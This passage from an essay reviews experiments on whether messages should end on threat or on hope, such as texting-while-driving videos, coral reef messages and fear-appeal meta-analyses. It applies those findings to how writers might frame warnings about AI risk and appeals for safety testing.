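Peinado compared the two videos that ended on negative emotion with the two that ended on positive emotion. Students who saw a negative ending were more opposed to texting while driving (2.08 against 2.26) and more confident that they could avoid it (5.63 against 5.42). They also thought harder about the video (4.91 against 4.63) and intended more strongly to talk to friends or family about the subject (4.01 against 3.65). All four differences were statistically significant. But the two groups had almost the same intention to avoid texting while driving (5.42 against 5.38).

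The differences are small. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who saw a negative ending would hold the stronger attitude about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the ending made no difference. The attitude result also depends on adjusting for sex, earlier texting and empathy. Without the adjustment, the gap of 0.18 points is slightly smaller than its margin of error. Adjusting is legitimate because Peinado measured all three before students saw the videos, and it makes the comparison more precise. However, Peinado kept only the adjustments that turned out to matter, which makes a chance result a little more likely.

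Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. Peinado compared the endings on about a dozen outcomes and found significant differences on seven, all in favour of the negative ending. These seven are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, since a student who thinks hard about a video is probably also more likely to discuss it.

Students who watched no video had an average attitude of 2.19, between the averages for the two kinds of ending. The videos that ended on the threat may have made students slightly more opposed to texting, and the others may have made them slightly less opposed, but both differences could easily be due to chance. A minute of video probably had very little effect on students who had heard such warnings for years.

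The videos also didn't show the complacency that Hornsey and Fielding found. If a happy ending made students complacent, it should have lowered their sense of danger, but they rated their chance of coming to harm from texting almost the same after a negative ending (5.88) as after a positive one (5.84). Students who saw only the hopeful clip gave the highest rating, 6.01. Of the two mixed videos, the one that ended with hope produced a slightly lower rating (5.68 against 5.91), but the difference was not significant.

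Peinado explains the results through depth of processing instead. Negative endings made students think harder, and because every video included a line about how easy it is to wait or pull over, thinking harder may have raised their confidence as well. If so, ending on the threat would help only a writer whose message contains a remedy that holds up when readers think about it. A reader who thinks harder about an AI warning is likely to question whether safety tests would catch a dangerous system, and might become less confident.

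### How much of the ending effect comes from order?

Since the ending effect pools single-emotion messages with mixed ones, it helps to see how much each pair of videos contributes to Peinado's averages.

Attitude scores were 0.20 points higher for the threat-only video than for the hope-only video, and 0.16 points higher for hope then threat than for threat then hope. Self-efficacy and depth of processing followed a similar pattern, with the two pairs contributing about equally. So the pooled result doesn't simply reflect the difference between the threat-only and hope-only videos. But with about 85 students in each group, Peinado could not distinguish the differences between the mixed videos from chance.

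The results for intention to talk were different. The two single-emotion videos scored about the same (3.82 and 3.76), but the mixed videos scored 4.20 when the threat came last and 3.50 when hope did, a statistically significant gap. This is the only clear difference between the mixed videos on any outcome Peinado measured for all their viewers, and the best evidence in the experiment that order matters.

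Comparing the mixed videos also avoids a problem with the footage. The frightening and hopeful clips came from different public service advertisements, and one may have been better made. In an early pretest, viewers found the frightening video less professional and less convincing than the hopeful one, so Peinado replaced the footage. With only one clip of each kind, a difference between the frightening and hopeful videos could reflect the particular crash and roadside stop they showed rather than a general effect of threat or hope. Both mixed videos contained both clips, so neither had the advantage of better footage.

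The mixed videos were longer, but length can't explain the ending effect because each kind of ending includes one short video and one long one. Length could explain why the mixed videos were more emotionally intense and made students think harder than the single-emotion ones. Peinado concedes that it may account for some of the difference in processing.

A more serious difficulty is that every video closed with a series of screens, so even the hope-then-threat video ended with a remedy and something to do, much like the dark version of the workplace film that Siegenthaler and colleagues used. A supporter of hopeful endings could reasonably cite this video as evidence for their own side. Peinado's results are much stronger evidence for putting the most frightening scene late and following it quickly with advice than for stopping at the crash.

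### One week later

People often intend to talk about something and then don't, so the follow-up matters. Within the week, 41.5 per cent of students who saw a video with a negative ending had talked about the video or about texting while driving, compared with 26.5 per cent of those who saw a positive ending. The negative-ending group had also talked with more kinds of people, such as friends, partners and parents. Peinado calls the result surprising because earlier research had found that people share good and bad experiences about equally often.

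For the mixed videos, the figures were 41 per cent when the threat came last and 27 per cent when hope came last. Peinado's test found no significant difference, but it controlled for how much students had intended to talk, which the videos had already changed. If a video gets people talking by making them want to, controlling for intention removes part of its effect. A rough calculation from the raw percentages gives a gap of 14 points with a margin of error of about 14, which is borderline.

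In the control group, which watched no video, 30 per cent of students reported talking about texting while driving, perhaps because they had just filled in a long questionnaire about it. Neither mixed video led to a significantly higher percentage.

Talk can also work against a message, for instance when friends swap stories about texting while driving without harm. Peinado asked students who had talked how far the conversation supported safe driving. Among the 56 who had seen a mixed video, the average was 5.64 out of 7 when the threat came last and 4.91 when hope came last, a significant difference. But students chose whether to talk, so a video that got more students with mixed feelings to talk would score lower on this measure even if it had done them no harm.

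Evidence from other campaigns is mixed. Peinado cites a study in which fear from advertisements against binge drinking led to conversations that were more critical of alcohol, which were associated with less binge drinking. But in a campaign to protect coal miners' hearing, talk after negative messages predicted worse results, while talk after positive and neutral messages predicted better ones. Frightening an audience may therefore not lead to the conversations a writer wants.

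It is also unclear whether these conversations changed anybody's driving. Students who had talked reported more self-efficacy than those who had not. This link disappeared once Peinado accounted for what students intended straight after the video, which suggests that the more determined students were more likely to talk. Peinado and Nabi conclude that talk may do more to spread a message and reinforce its effects than to create change. That would still be valuable for a political problem such as AI, where a conversation may reach a voter who never saw the warning.

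Few students could provide evidence on driving, since only about half had driven in the week before the experiment. Of those who talked and answered the follow-up question about driving, 77 had driven in the week between. Peinado used these data to test whether talk and beliefs predicted texting, but does not report whether later driving differed by ending or by order. Intentions straight after the video predicted later behaviour better than talk did, and the ending made almost no difference to those intentions. On present evidence, ending on the threat gets people to think and talk a little more, but may not make them drive more safely.

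### Might the usual order do harm?

The threat-then-hope video, which is the most like a standard fear appeal, had the worst average in the table for attitude, self-efficacy and intention to talk. Peinado raises the possibility that this order does some damage, though less than a full boomerang, in which a message pushes people towards the behaviour it warns against. Peinado suggests that health campaigns might need to reconsider how they use fear appeals if other experiments find the same thing.

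The evidence for harm is weak. Among all participants, students who saw threat then hope did not differ significantly in attitude from those who saw no video (2.32 against 2.19). The comparison that suggests harm covers only students who later talked about texting, 23 who had seen this video and 21 who had seen none. Those 21 were unusually opposed to texting, probably because without a video to prompt them, only students with strong views brought it up. The difference between the two groups is therefore probably due more to who chose to talk than to the video.

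The usual order did slightly worse than the reverse on most measures, but only the difference in intention to talk is reliable. These results justify repeating the experiment with more people, but they are too weak to justify rewriting a health department's advertisements.

Readers of the published work could easily miss this result. Peinado's dissertation abstract reports the advantage of ending on negative emotion, but the abstract of Peinado and Nabi's 2024 article leaves it out and stresses the benefits of emotional shifts. It describes an indirect effect, in which messages with a shift generated more talk than single-emotion messages because they were more intense and made people think more deeply. In the dissertation's figures, 34 per cent of students talked after a mixed video, the same share as after a single-emotion one. The difference between endings was 15 percentage points.

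The emphasis may simply reflect the study's design, since it was designed to test shifts and found the ending effect by accident. Nabi, who supervised the dissertation, has also long argued for combining the two emotions. "We can think of hope and fear as the carrot and the stick," Nabi told Penn State, and said that together they may work especially well. Peinado's results are consistent with this, because the video that most encouraged students to talk used both.

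### The reply from those who favour hope

Supporters of hopeful endings can accept Hornsey and Fielding's results but argue that they concern reassurance rather than hope. A report that emissions have stopped growing lowers the perceived danger without asking readers to do anything. Readers who worried less after this news may have been reasoning well, since slower growth in emissions is some evidence of a smaller risk. The AI equivalent would be a closing paragraph about how much safer the latest systems are. A paragraph about laws that voters could demand would not reassure readers in this way, because the situation improves only if somebody acts.

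Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), an opinion essay, describes a survey that distinguished constructive hope, such as the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, from false hope, such as the belief that nature will take care of the problem. People with more constructive hope were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, while people with more false hope were less willing. The worry that hope makes people complacent therefore seems justified only for false hope.

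The survey also gives some support to ending on the threat. People with constructive doubts, such as the belief that most people are unwilling to act, tended to be more politically engaged, while those with the fatalistic belief that humans can't affect the climate tended to be less engaged. So a reader can finish an article feeling gloomy about other people and still sign a petition. But surveys can't show whether the doubt or the engagement came first, and years of campaigning could make people doubt that others will help.

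van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019), in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, draw a related distinction between two ways of coping. Hope can help people manage their feelings about a problem, or it can help them deal with the problem itself. If it only does the former, people may feel better and do nothing, which is what those who prefer to end on the threat expect. Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)* argues for looking beyond hope altogether and giving people the power to solve problems through joint action.

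A fair test of the hopeful ending would therefore need better material than a progress report. In *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, Feldman and Hart (2015) used more suitable messages, which emphasised that people can take part in politics, that the political system responds to them, or that political action would help with climate change. They compared these with a message only about the harm from climate change. Readers seem unlikely to take any of the efficacy messages as permission to relax.

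There is also some evidence that a happy ending need not reduce the sense of threat. Peinado describes an experiment by Carrera, Muñoz and Caballero (2010) on excessive drinking, in which a character nearly dies and then makes a joyful recovery. Readers of this story perceived about as much threat as readers of a purely negative one, but had more faith in the recommended behaviour and formed better intentions. However, an earlier experiment by the same team found that a story that went from joy to a death from drinking also led to better intentions than a purely negative one. Because the team tested the two orders in separate studies, the results can't settle which is better.

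The most direct objection to ending on the threat is that it may make people less willing to believe the threat is real. *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a Berkeley study in which people read articles about global warming that ended either on dire consequences or on possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing that global warming is real. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says that dire warnings threaten people's sense that the world is safe, stable and fair, and that some people protect that sense by discounting the evidence.

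The articles differed in content as well as emotion, so this is evidence for including solutions, not for a particular order. Hornsey and Fielding measured how motivated people were to reduce emissions, while the Berkeley researchers measured whether people accepted that there was a problem, so both findings could be true. Someone who already believes in a danger may lose motivation when they hear that things are improving, while a sceptic may refuse to believe in it until they hear that something can be done. Many people who read a warning about AI catastrophe will be sceptics, and a frightening final paragraph could give them another reason to reject it.

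## The case that order adds little

On a third view, a message's effect comes mostly from its content, intensity and length, and reordering its parts changes little. Both versions of the AI warning state that billions of people could die and that governments can require safety tests. A reader who finds the danger believable and the tests worthwhile will probably do so whichever comes first, and one who thinks the whole subject is science fiction will dismiss either version.

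People can hold this view and still think emotion is important. A frightening sentence may make a reader take the danger seriously whether it comes at the start or at the end. The warning takes less than half a minute to read, so readers still remember the first sentence when they reach the last.

If this view is right, two messages with the same parts in opposite order should have about the same effect. Any advantage of mixed messages over single-emotion ones should also shrink when both have the same length and information. Researchers have mostly compared mixed messages with single-emotion ones and seldom compared the two orders directly, so the evidence is better on whether an emotional shift helps at all than on which order works better.

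### Reefs and forests

The largest experiment to reverse the order used environmental messages about either coral reefs or forests. *Awesome, Awful* (2024), a Penn State study in *Media Psychology*, involved 979 American adults. One group saw only the beauty of nature, one saw only the damage people do to it, and two saw both, in opposite orders. A fifth group served as a control.

The researchers first looked for contrast effects. A dying reef might look worse to someone who has just admired a healthy one, and a healthy reef more wonderful after a dying one. They found no sign of this for awe, hope, sadness or fear. This weakens the case for ending on hope because earlier fear will strengthen it, and the case for ending on the threat because earlier hope will make it feel worse.

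They also looked for poignancy, the feeling of being happy and sad at once, as parents may be when a child leaves home. The mixed messages did produce more poignancy than the single-emotion ones, and people who felt more of it were more eager to share the message. But overall, people who saw mixed messages were no more eager to share them, and no more supportive of environmental policies, than people who saw single-emotion ones. Something else may have cancelled the benefit of poignancy. For instance, awe may also make people want to share, and a message that is half about damage has less time for the beauty that could inspire it.

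If the groups were the same size, about 390 people saw a mixed message and about 390 saw a single-emotion one. The margin of error on that comparison is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a typical seven-point scale. The researchers would probably have detected a benefit of 0.3 points, so the result is fairly good evidence against anything larger.

No one can save a coral reef alone, and support for a policy is a political outcome, so in these respects the experiment is closer to a warning about AI catastrophe than a video about texting is. But a viewer who has seen a healthy reef knows what could be lost, not how to protect it. An AI warning could use the same structure by describing a good future and then how it might be lost. The experiment is weaker evidence about where to mention a remedy such as safety tests.

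### Readers who felt the shift

Ophir, Sangalang and Cappella (2021) tested a story of about 1,000 words on 385 smokers and then ran a second experiment with 586. The smokers' emotions shifted as planned, but the shift didn't make them more engaged in the story. This is a good answer to the suggestion that when an emotional shift fails to persuade, readers never felt it.

Nabi and Green's explanation of why emotional shifts persuade depends on that engagement. The absence of that engagement is more direct evidence against their explanation than a lack of attitude change would be, because attitudes can stay the same for many other reasons.

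These stories moved from hope to negative emotion, so they don't test the usual order of a fear appeal, and someone who favours a hopeful ending could object to them for that reason. But emotional shifts in general are supposed to hold attention, and Nabi and Green's reasoning gives no obvious grounds for expecting a shift towards hope to do so when a shift away from it does not.

McAllister's dissertation *Emotions in Motion* (2020) is even less favourable to emotional shifts, because its single-emotion stories did better than its mixed ones. *Emotional shifts, event-congruent emotions, and transportation in narrative persuasion* (Schmidt, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) reports that McAllister's stories were all between 563 and 577 words long, so differences in length can't explain the result.

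Schmidt and colleagues list these studies with a 2019 article by Sangalang, Ophir and Cappella as evidence that a steady emotion can persuade at least as well as a changing one. The same three researchers wrote the 2019 article and the 2021 work, so it would be unwise to count them as independent findings. The list of studies on the other side is longer and includes Carrera and colleagues' work on drinking, the anti-speeding advertisements and the first restorative story. Several of those compared a mixed story with a wholly negative one, so the benefit may have come from adding good news rather than from changing the emotion.

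In another experiment, Adams, Nabi and colleagues (2022) used a story from the Know the Truth campaign to study how emotional shifts affect young people's perceptions of opioid risk. Schmidt and colleagues mention it among the relevant comparisons but don't count it for or against emotional shifts.

### Absorbed but not much persuaded

The best-known evidence for emotional shifts is the experiment on vodka and energy drinks, which Alam and Jiyeon So published in a journal in 2020. Readers of the mixed stories were more absorbed than readers of the single-emotion stories (4.52 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). They also identified more with Justin, the student whose heart stops, meaning they shared more of his feelings and point of view (3.94 against 3.39).

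The mixed stories were longer, which could explain both results. They also had more of a plot. In the wholly positive story, Justin drinks, enjoys himself and comes to no harm, so it is unsurprising that readers found it less absorbing (3.93) than a story in which he nearly dies. The wholly negative story scored 4.29, and the two mixed stories averaged about 4.5. Leaving the wholly positive story out of the comparison removes roughly half of the apparent benefit of a shift.

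Alam tested the effects on attitudes and intentions as indirect effects through absorption or identification. The effect through absorption was tiny, as the earlier calculation showed, and the effect through identification is smaller. Multiplying the estimates for each step of the latter (0.24, 0.13, −0.55 and 0.55) gives about −0.009 standard deviations in the intention to drink the mixture.

Schmidt and colleagues point out that the wholly positive story also contained no information about risk. Any difference in beliefs between readers of that story and readers of a mixed one could therefore come from learning that the drinks might stop your heart, rather than from a change of emotion.

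Alam also offered students eight topics to read about afterwards, such as the negative consequences of the drinks, and recorded how many pages they opened and how long they spent on them. About four in five students opened at least one page, so there was plenty of behaviour to compare. Emotional shifts made no significant difference to the number of pages or the time spent. Students who had read a mixed story were also no more likely to want to share it, but only 20 of the 347 students wanted to share any version, which is too few to conclude much from.

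Readers were almost equally absorbed in the two mixed stories, whether the cardiac arrest came last (4.56) or the fun did (4.45). Order made no clear difference to identification, reading further or sharing.

Later writers have made these findings sound stronger. Hominski and Lin cite Alam and So as showing that messages that move from fear to reassurance persuade better than fear alone. But Justin's memory of a night out is not reassurance, and the benefits were mostly in absorption. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says in a summary of Peinado and Nabi's work on texting that shifting emotions made people process the messages more, which strengthened their intentions to avoid texting and led to less texting a week later. This describes a chain of indirect effects, but a campaigner could easily take it to mean that people who saw the mixed videos texted less than people who saw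 the others.

### The same story with a different middle

To remove the problem of length, Schmidt and colleagues wrote two versions of each of two stories, with the same beginning, happy ending and word count. Only the middle differed: one version stayed happy throughout, while the other became sad and then recovered. A professional narrator recorded them, and each recording lasted about nine minutes.

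In the first story, Simon has almost finished his degree but doubts that he chose the right subject. His parents announce that they are emigrating, which inspires him in the happy version and makes him feel left behind in the other. Either way he changes subject, and ten years later he has no regrets. In the second story, a care robot gives a nurse more time to spend with an elderly woman called Maria. Halfway through, Maria's daughter calls to either confirm or cancel her Christmas visit.

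The researchers asked participants, mostly students, what they believed about changing subject or about care robots two to three weeks before the story and again after it. They expected the version with the sad middle to be more persuasive, but the happy version did slightly better in both experiments, which had 100 and 108 listeners. Adjusted for people's earlier beliefs, the gap was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in each experiment.

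The evidence for even this small gap is weaker than it looks. Schmidt and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction, although the difference went against their prediction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 in the first experiment and 5 times in 100 in the second. Both results are borderline, but they are more convincing together than either is alone because they are in the same direction.

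The sad version of Simon's story may also have contained a weaker argument, since a man who changes course because his parents inspired him may make the change look more appealing than one who does so because he feels abandoned. Maria's telephone call avoids this problem because it has nothing to do with the robot. However, the call did not make listeners feel very bad. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating stayed positive, falling from 0.88 to 0.26 and then rising to 1.24.

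The changes in Maria's experiment fit the third view fairly well. Belief in the benefits of care robots rose by 0.7 points among people who heard the happy version and by 0.5 among those who heard the sad one. Most of the change therefore occurred with either version. Because everyone heard a story, some of the rise may have had another cause, such as having thought about robots since the first questionnaire.

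Schmidt and colleagues did find some support for emotional shifts. Among listeners who heard a version with a sad middle, those who were more absorbed believed the story's message more strongly. Absorption made no significant difference among those who heard a happy version. They suggest that a pleasant story may persuade by being easy to follow, since people tend to take ease as a sign of truth, whereas a story with a sad turn has to keep its audience absorbed. But the study did not assign listeners to be more or less absorbed, so absorption may not have caused the stronger beliefs.

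Neither story was a warning, and both versions of each ended happily, so these experiments can't show whether to put the threat first or last. The results also favor staying cheerful throughout. That is possible in a story about a helpful robot, but not for most writers on catastrophe, because a warning has to mention something unpleasant.

### Two vaccine experiments from 2026

The most recent experiments have not strengthened the case for emotional shifts, though one of them is a poor test. Vaccination intentions did not differ significantly between Hominski and Lin's three HPV messages, but this is weak evidence for the third view. The threat part told students that researchers had not linked antibody tests directly to immunity and had not identified the minimum level of antibodies that protects people. These statements are more likely to raise doubts about the vaccine than fear of the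 virus.

Hominski and Lin asked students to choose a description of the message's tone, and only a minority of those who saw the mixed messages recognised the intended change. Students also rated how much their emotions had shifted, and the three messages averaged 3.02, 3.18 and 3.23 out of 7. Since the messages felt much the same, the lack of difference in students' intentions is no evidence about what a real change of emotion would do.

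Lee and colleagues measured students' physical responses as well as asking about their feelings. During the videos that mixed hope with loss, students' heart rates slowed more, a sign of attention, and their frowning muscles became more active. Yet these videos left students slightly less favourable to the vaccine requirement (5.63 against 5.85 out of 7). The researchers had kept the length and amount of information about the same across the videos.

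Their explanation is that a shift makes people process a message more intensely without determining what they conclude. A noticeable change of tone may also remind viewers that somebody is trying to persuade them, which would explain the increase in scepticism. Each student watched all four videos in one sitting, so the changes of tone were probably more obvious than to someone who came across a single video online.

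This result counts against the simplest version of the third view, that emotional shifts have little effect. The shifts seem to affect attention, at least in a laboratory, but this doesn't reliably lead people to agree with the message.

### Would it be different in a film or a book?

Defenders of emotional flow can reply that these messages are too short to show the effect. Ophir and colleagues suggest that the experience may be different in a work closer in length to a feature film or a novel. Schmidt and colleagues agree that the effect may appear only above a certain length, and add that a long story that stays happy throughout may come to seem boring or implausible.

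The reply is plausible, but the existing studies don't show shifts working better as stories get longer. The clearest gain in absorption came from Alam's mixed stories, which were under 450 words and were compared with shorter stories. McAllister found a disadvantage at about 570 words, Ophir and colleagues found no gain in engagement at about 1,000, and Schmidt and colleagues found a slight disadvantage at about 1,400. The studies differed too much in their subjects and outcomes to be a proper test of length, and even 1,400 words is far shorter than a book.

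Before testing the stories about Simon and Maria, Winkler, Appel and colleagues (2022) gave students a longer story, of 3,180 words, in *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion*. It is about Stina and Jon, former lovers who meet again in an Icelandic retirement home and kill themselves together when the staff and their families try to separate them. Readers wrote an "E" in the margin whenever they felt an emotion. Afterwards they chose up to 24 of these moments and rated how much anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust they had felt at each. The researchers counted an emotional shift whenever the strongest emotion changed.

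The 128 readers in the first experiment had about 14 emotional shifts each. Readers who had more shifts were more absorbed (a correlation of 0.32), as were those whose shifts were more intense (0.45). But neither the number nor the intensity of shifts was reliably related to readers' views on romance or suicide in old age. In the second experiment, which used a piece of journalism, readers with more or stronger shifts felt more favourably about the subject of the piece and were keener to share it.

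Winkler and colleagues measured emotional shifts rather than assigning them, so the correlations may reflect differences between readers. Someone who responds strongly to stories will probably be more absorbed and write more in the margin. The intensity measure adds up the changes from one rating to the next, so it also gives higher scores to people who tend to use the ends of a scale.

The researchers assigned which review, if any, students read before the story. Students who read a hostile review were less absorbed than those who read none (4.77 against 5.44 out of 7), but the average number of shifts was almost the same (13.2 and 13.9). That drop in absorption is larger than the gain Alam found from emotional shifts, although the two studies used different questions. What people hear about a film before they watch it may affect their absorption more than the order of its scenes.

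The pilot study for this work also shows how little control a writer has over emotional flow. Readers of the same story marked from 4 to 122 emotional moments. A director can put a hopeful scene after a frightening one, but in a long work each viewer will have many smaller changes of feeling that the director did not plan.

The argument about length may still be right. A feature film almost has to contain emotional shifts, so its director can't realistically leave them out. The useful experiment would edit one long film so that the same hopeful material comes early in one version and late in another, then compare the audiences. None of the experiments above did this, so the case for emotional flow in films rests mainly on theory and on the fact that successful stories have ups and downs. But successful stories also have likeable characters and good dialogue, so we can't tell from their popularity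 which ingredient persuades people.

### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

Research on whether emotional shifts contribute to the effects of stories is "scarce, inconclusive", according to Winkler's doctoral dissertation on the subject. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, could settle the matter, but there doesn't seem to be one on emotional flow. The nearest is a 2015 meta-analysis by Shen, Sheer and Li of 25 studies of health stories, with 9,330 participants. The stories had a small effect overall on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with a correlation of 0.063. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones.

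That correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between people who received a story and people who did not. Rearranging a story seems unlikely to matter more, in most cases, than telling it at all, so 0.13 is a reasonable guess at the largest effect order could have in a typical health message. Three of the experiments tested the same parts in both orders. The margins of error here are rough estimates based on group sizes.

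| Experiment | People who received each order | Margin of error on the order effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Peinado | 87 and 83 | 0.30 |
| Alam | 88 and 74 | 0.31 |
| *Awesome, Awful* | about 196 each | 0.20 |

All three margins are larger than 0.13. Even if the three experiments had measured the same outcome and could be pooled, the margin would be about 0.15. All three could therefore have missed an order effect as large as the whole effect of an ordinary health story. Researchers would need about 1,000 people for each order to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size.

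Peinado did find one clear difference, in students' intentions to talk about texting while driving. But Peinado measured about a dozen outcomes, and one of them might easily differ by luck. That could explain the result, though the students' later conversations leaned in the same direction.

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. In the advertising experiments, people preferred one order when they felt the emotions and the opposite order when they merely judged them. Similarly, a reader who is already worried about AI might respond better to a warning that ends with hope, while a reader who has never thought about it might need one that ends with the danger. If an experiment mixed the two kinds of reader in equal numbers, order would appear to make no difference.

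So the experiments support "order adds little" much better than "order adds nothing", and the distinction matters when the audience is large. Suppose a million people watch a film, and half of them would support mandatory safety tests afterward. If a better order raised support by 0.13 standard deviations, about 50,000 more viewers would support the tests, and moving a scene costs very little. But the director would have to know which order was better for that audience, and the existing experiments are too small to show this.

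## What the hopeful part has to say

Whether hope makes readers comfortable or gives them a reason to act may depend on what the hopeful part contains. After describing how people might lose control of AI, a writer could close with any of these invented sentences:

| What the ending offers | Example |
|---|---|
| Reassurance that the danger is shrinking | The newest AI systems obey their operators more reliably than the ones they replaced. |
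| A picture of a good future | AI that stays under human control could help doctors cure diseases that have killed people for centuries. |
| Evidence that a remedy works | Independent testers have already found dangerous faults in time for companies to fix them. |
| A task for the audience | Write to your representative this week and ask for a law that requires independent safety tests. |

Hornsey and Fielding found that motivation dropped after readers got good news about carbon emissions, which told them outright that they had less to fear. Only the first sentence does the same, so the finding tells us much less about the other three.

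According to *Re-visiting hope as a discrete emotion and its role in Persuasion*, a message can produce hope by pointing out a gap between the present and a goal, along with a good but uncertain prospect of closing it. Reassurance instead makes the gap look smaller. A picture of a good future supplies the goal, but readers still need some reason to think that people can reach it. In the paper's experiment, which used messages about sugary drinks, hope affected both people's plans to drink less and their support for related public policies, beyond the effect of fear. The effect on policy support is encouraging for AI warnings, which are usually meant to win support for a policy.

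### Hope in the middle of a fear appeal

Nabi and Myrick looked for hope in ordinary fear appeals by analysing two existing data sets on sun protection, both described in Penn State's *Fear and Hoping*. In the first, 341 people aged 17 to 72 read an article about skin cancer that looked like a page from the health site WebMD. It covered how likely people are to get skin cancer, then how serious it is, and finally what they can do about it and how well those measures work. The readers then reported how hopeful, optimistic and encouraged they felt. In the second, 382 students watched a video about melanoma, and 367 of them answered another survey a week later.

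In both data sets, the link between hope and the intention to protect one's skin depended on self-efficacy, or how capable people felt. Hope also predicted intentions by itself, but *Uplifting Fear Appeals* describes this result as less consistent. The effects remained after Nabi and Myrick accounted for people's beliefs about the threat and about efficacy, so hope seems to be more than belief in the remedy.

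However, Nabi and Myrick measured hope rather than assigning it. Someone who already wears sunscreen every day may find the article encouraging and also firmly intend to keep wearing it. Penn State reports that hope played a part in what students did over the following week, but existing habits could also explain that.

*Hope in the Depths of Despair* describes an experiment in which people read about HPV infection and genital warts, and then about how well the vaccine works. Belief in the remedy raised hope more among people who saw the threat as greater, and those who felt more hope intended more strongly to protect themselves. This is a reason not to play down the danger to make a message hopeful, since readers who don't think AI is dangerous have little reason to feel hope when they learn that safety tests work.

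### Evidence that a remedy works

The best evidence on what the hopeful part should include comes from meta-analyses of fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues also recorded whether the frightening message included an efficacy statement, meaning any assurance that people could take the recommended action or that it would work.

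Frightening messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and those without one had an average effect of 0.21. If we picked one person at random from the group that saw the frightening message and one from the comparison group, the first would score higher on the study's outcome about 62 times in 100 with an efficacy statement and 56 times without. Frightening people without offering a way out still helped on average, though only about half as much. Some theorists had predicted that it would backfire, so this result counts against the strictest reading of the extended parallel process model.

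An efficacy statement can be evidence for a remedy or encouragement to the reader. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two. It combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people, with only intentions and behaviour as outcomes.

| Information in the message | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works (response efficacy) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
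| You can do it (self-efficacy) | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Messages that said the remedy works had clearly larger effects, while telling people that they could carry it out made no significant difference. Bigsby and Albarracín advise writers to "always include positive response efficacy information".

These averages come from different studies, and researchers who explained the remedy may have written better messages overall. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked at 19 comparisons in which a single study varied the efficacy information, and the advantage was much larger, at 0.79 standard deviations. But in some of these studies the comparison group read that the remedy was poor, for example that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer. Part of the 0.79 may be the harm done by telling people the remedy was poor.

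The result on self-efficacy is less secure, because only one of the 84 manuscripts in the meta-analysis varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy information. Bigsby and Albarracín also summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, in which interventions that actually raised both beliefs had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. So feeling capable may matter a good deal, even if telling people that something is easy doesn't make them feel capable.

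Researchers still disagree about whether to frighten people at all. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes an emerging consensus against fear appeals and cites a review by Ruiter and colleagues, who concluded that messages about efficacy protect health better than threatening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found very few circumstances in which fear appeals fail. Both sides agree, however, that a message should make a good case for the remedy it recommends.

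About 80 per cent of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health. For the 11 on the environment or society, the average effect of a fear appeal was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no significant differences between topics, so the gap may not be real. But it would make sense for fear appeals to work less well for dangers people can't avoid on their own, such as environmental damage and risks from AI.

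Another difference is that sunscreen protects only the people who wear it, whereas safety tests for AI would protect everybody, including people who never asked for them. Evidence that sunscreen works is therefore a reason to wear it. But a reader who learns that testers are already catching dangerous faults may feel reassured and conclude that the testers don't need letters from the public. To avoid this, the writer has to say what the remedy still lacks. The third sentence in the table of endings would be safer if it also explained that companies can refuse the tests.

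Specific evidence can make a remedy more believable. In *The Effects of Vaccine Efficacy Information on Vaccination Intentions*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) invented a disease called Sebarisus and told students how well a vaccine worked against it. Some read that it was 60 per cent effective at preventing infection, and others that it was 95 per cent effective. Others read that it was 100 per cent effective at preventing severe illness, either alone or with one of the infection figures. Among the 337 students who finished, the high figure for severe illness strengthened the belief that the vaccine worked. That belief was associated with a stronger intention to get vaccinated, partly through hope. Lu and colleagues assigned the figures at random, so there is good evidence that the severe-illness figure strengthened the belief, but the usual doubts about indirect effects apply to the links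 with hope and intention.

Someone writing about AI risk has no such figure, because nobody can run a trial in which only half the world has safety tests. The nearest substitutes are probably cases in which tests caught a fault, or the record of inspections in another dangerous industry.

Readers seem to notice whether advice is good. In *Examining the Effects of Hope and Fear Appeals on Cognitive Processing*, Underhill (2012) gave people a hopeful, frightening or purely rational message with either good or poor recommendations for achieving financial security. The quality of the recommendations strongly influenced people's thoughts about them, and Underhill found no sign that this depended on whether the message was hopeful or frightening. Readers of the hopeful message argued with it less and remembered more of the advice, but readers of the frightening message had more supportive thoughts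 about the recommendations.

### A task for the audience

People often approve of advice without taking it. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied how frightening a message about tetanus was, and whether it gave people a specific plan for getting a tetanus injection or only a general recommendation. More fear led to more favourable attitudes and stronger intentions, but people given the specific plan were more likely to get the injection. The level of fear made no difference to whether people got it, although some fear seemed to be necessary.

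If the same holds for AI, a frightening film might leave many viewers intending to act, but how many of them do so might depend on whether it includes an address and a date. "Write to your representative this week" is closer to a plan than "we must all demand better", and adding a link to the right address would bring it closer still.

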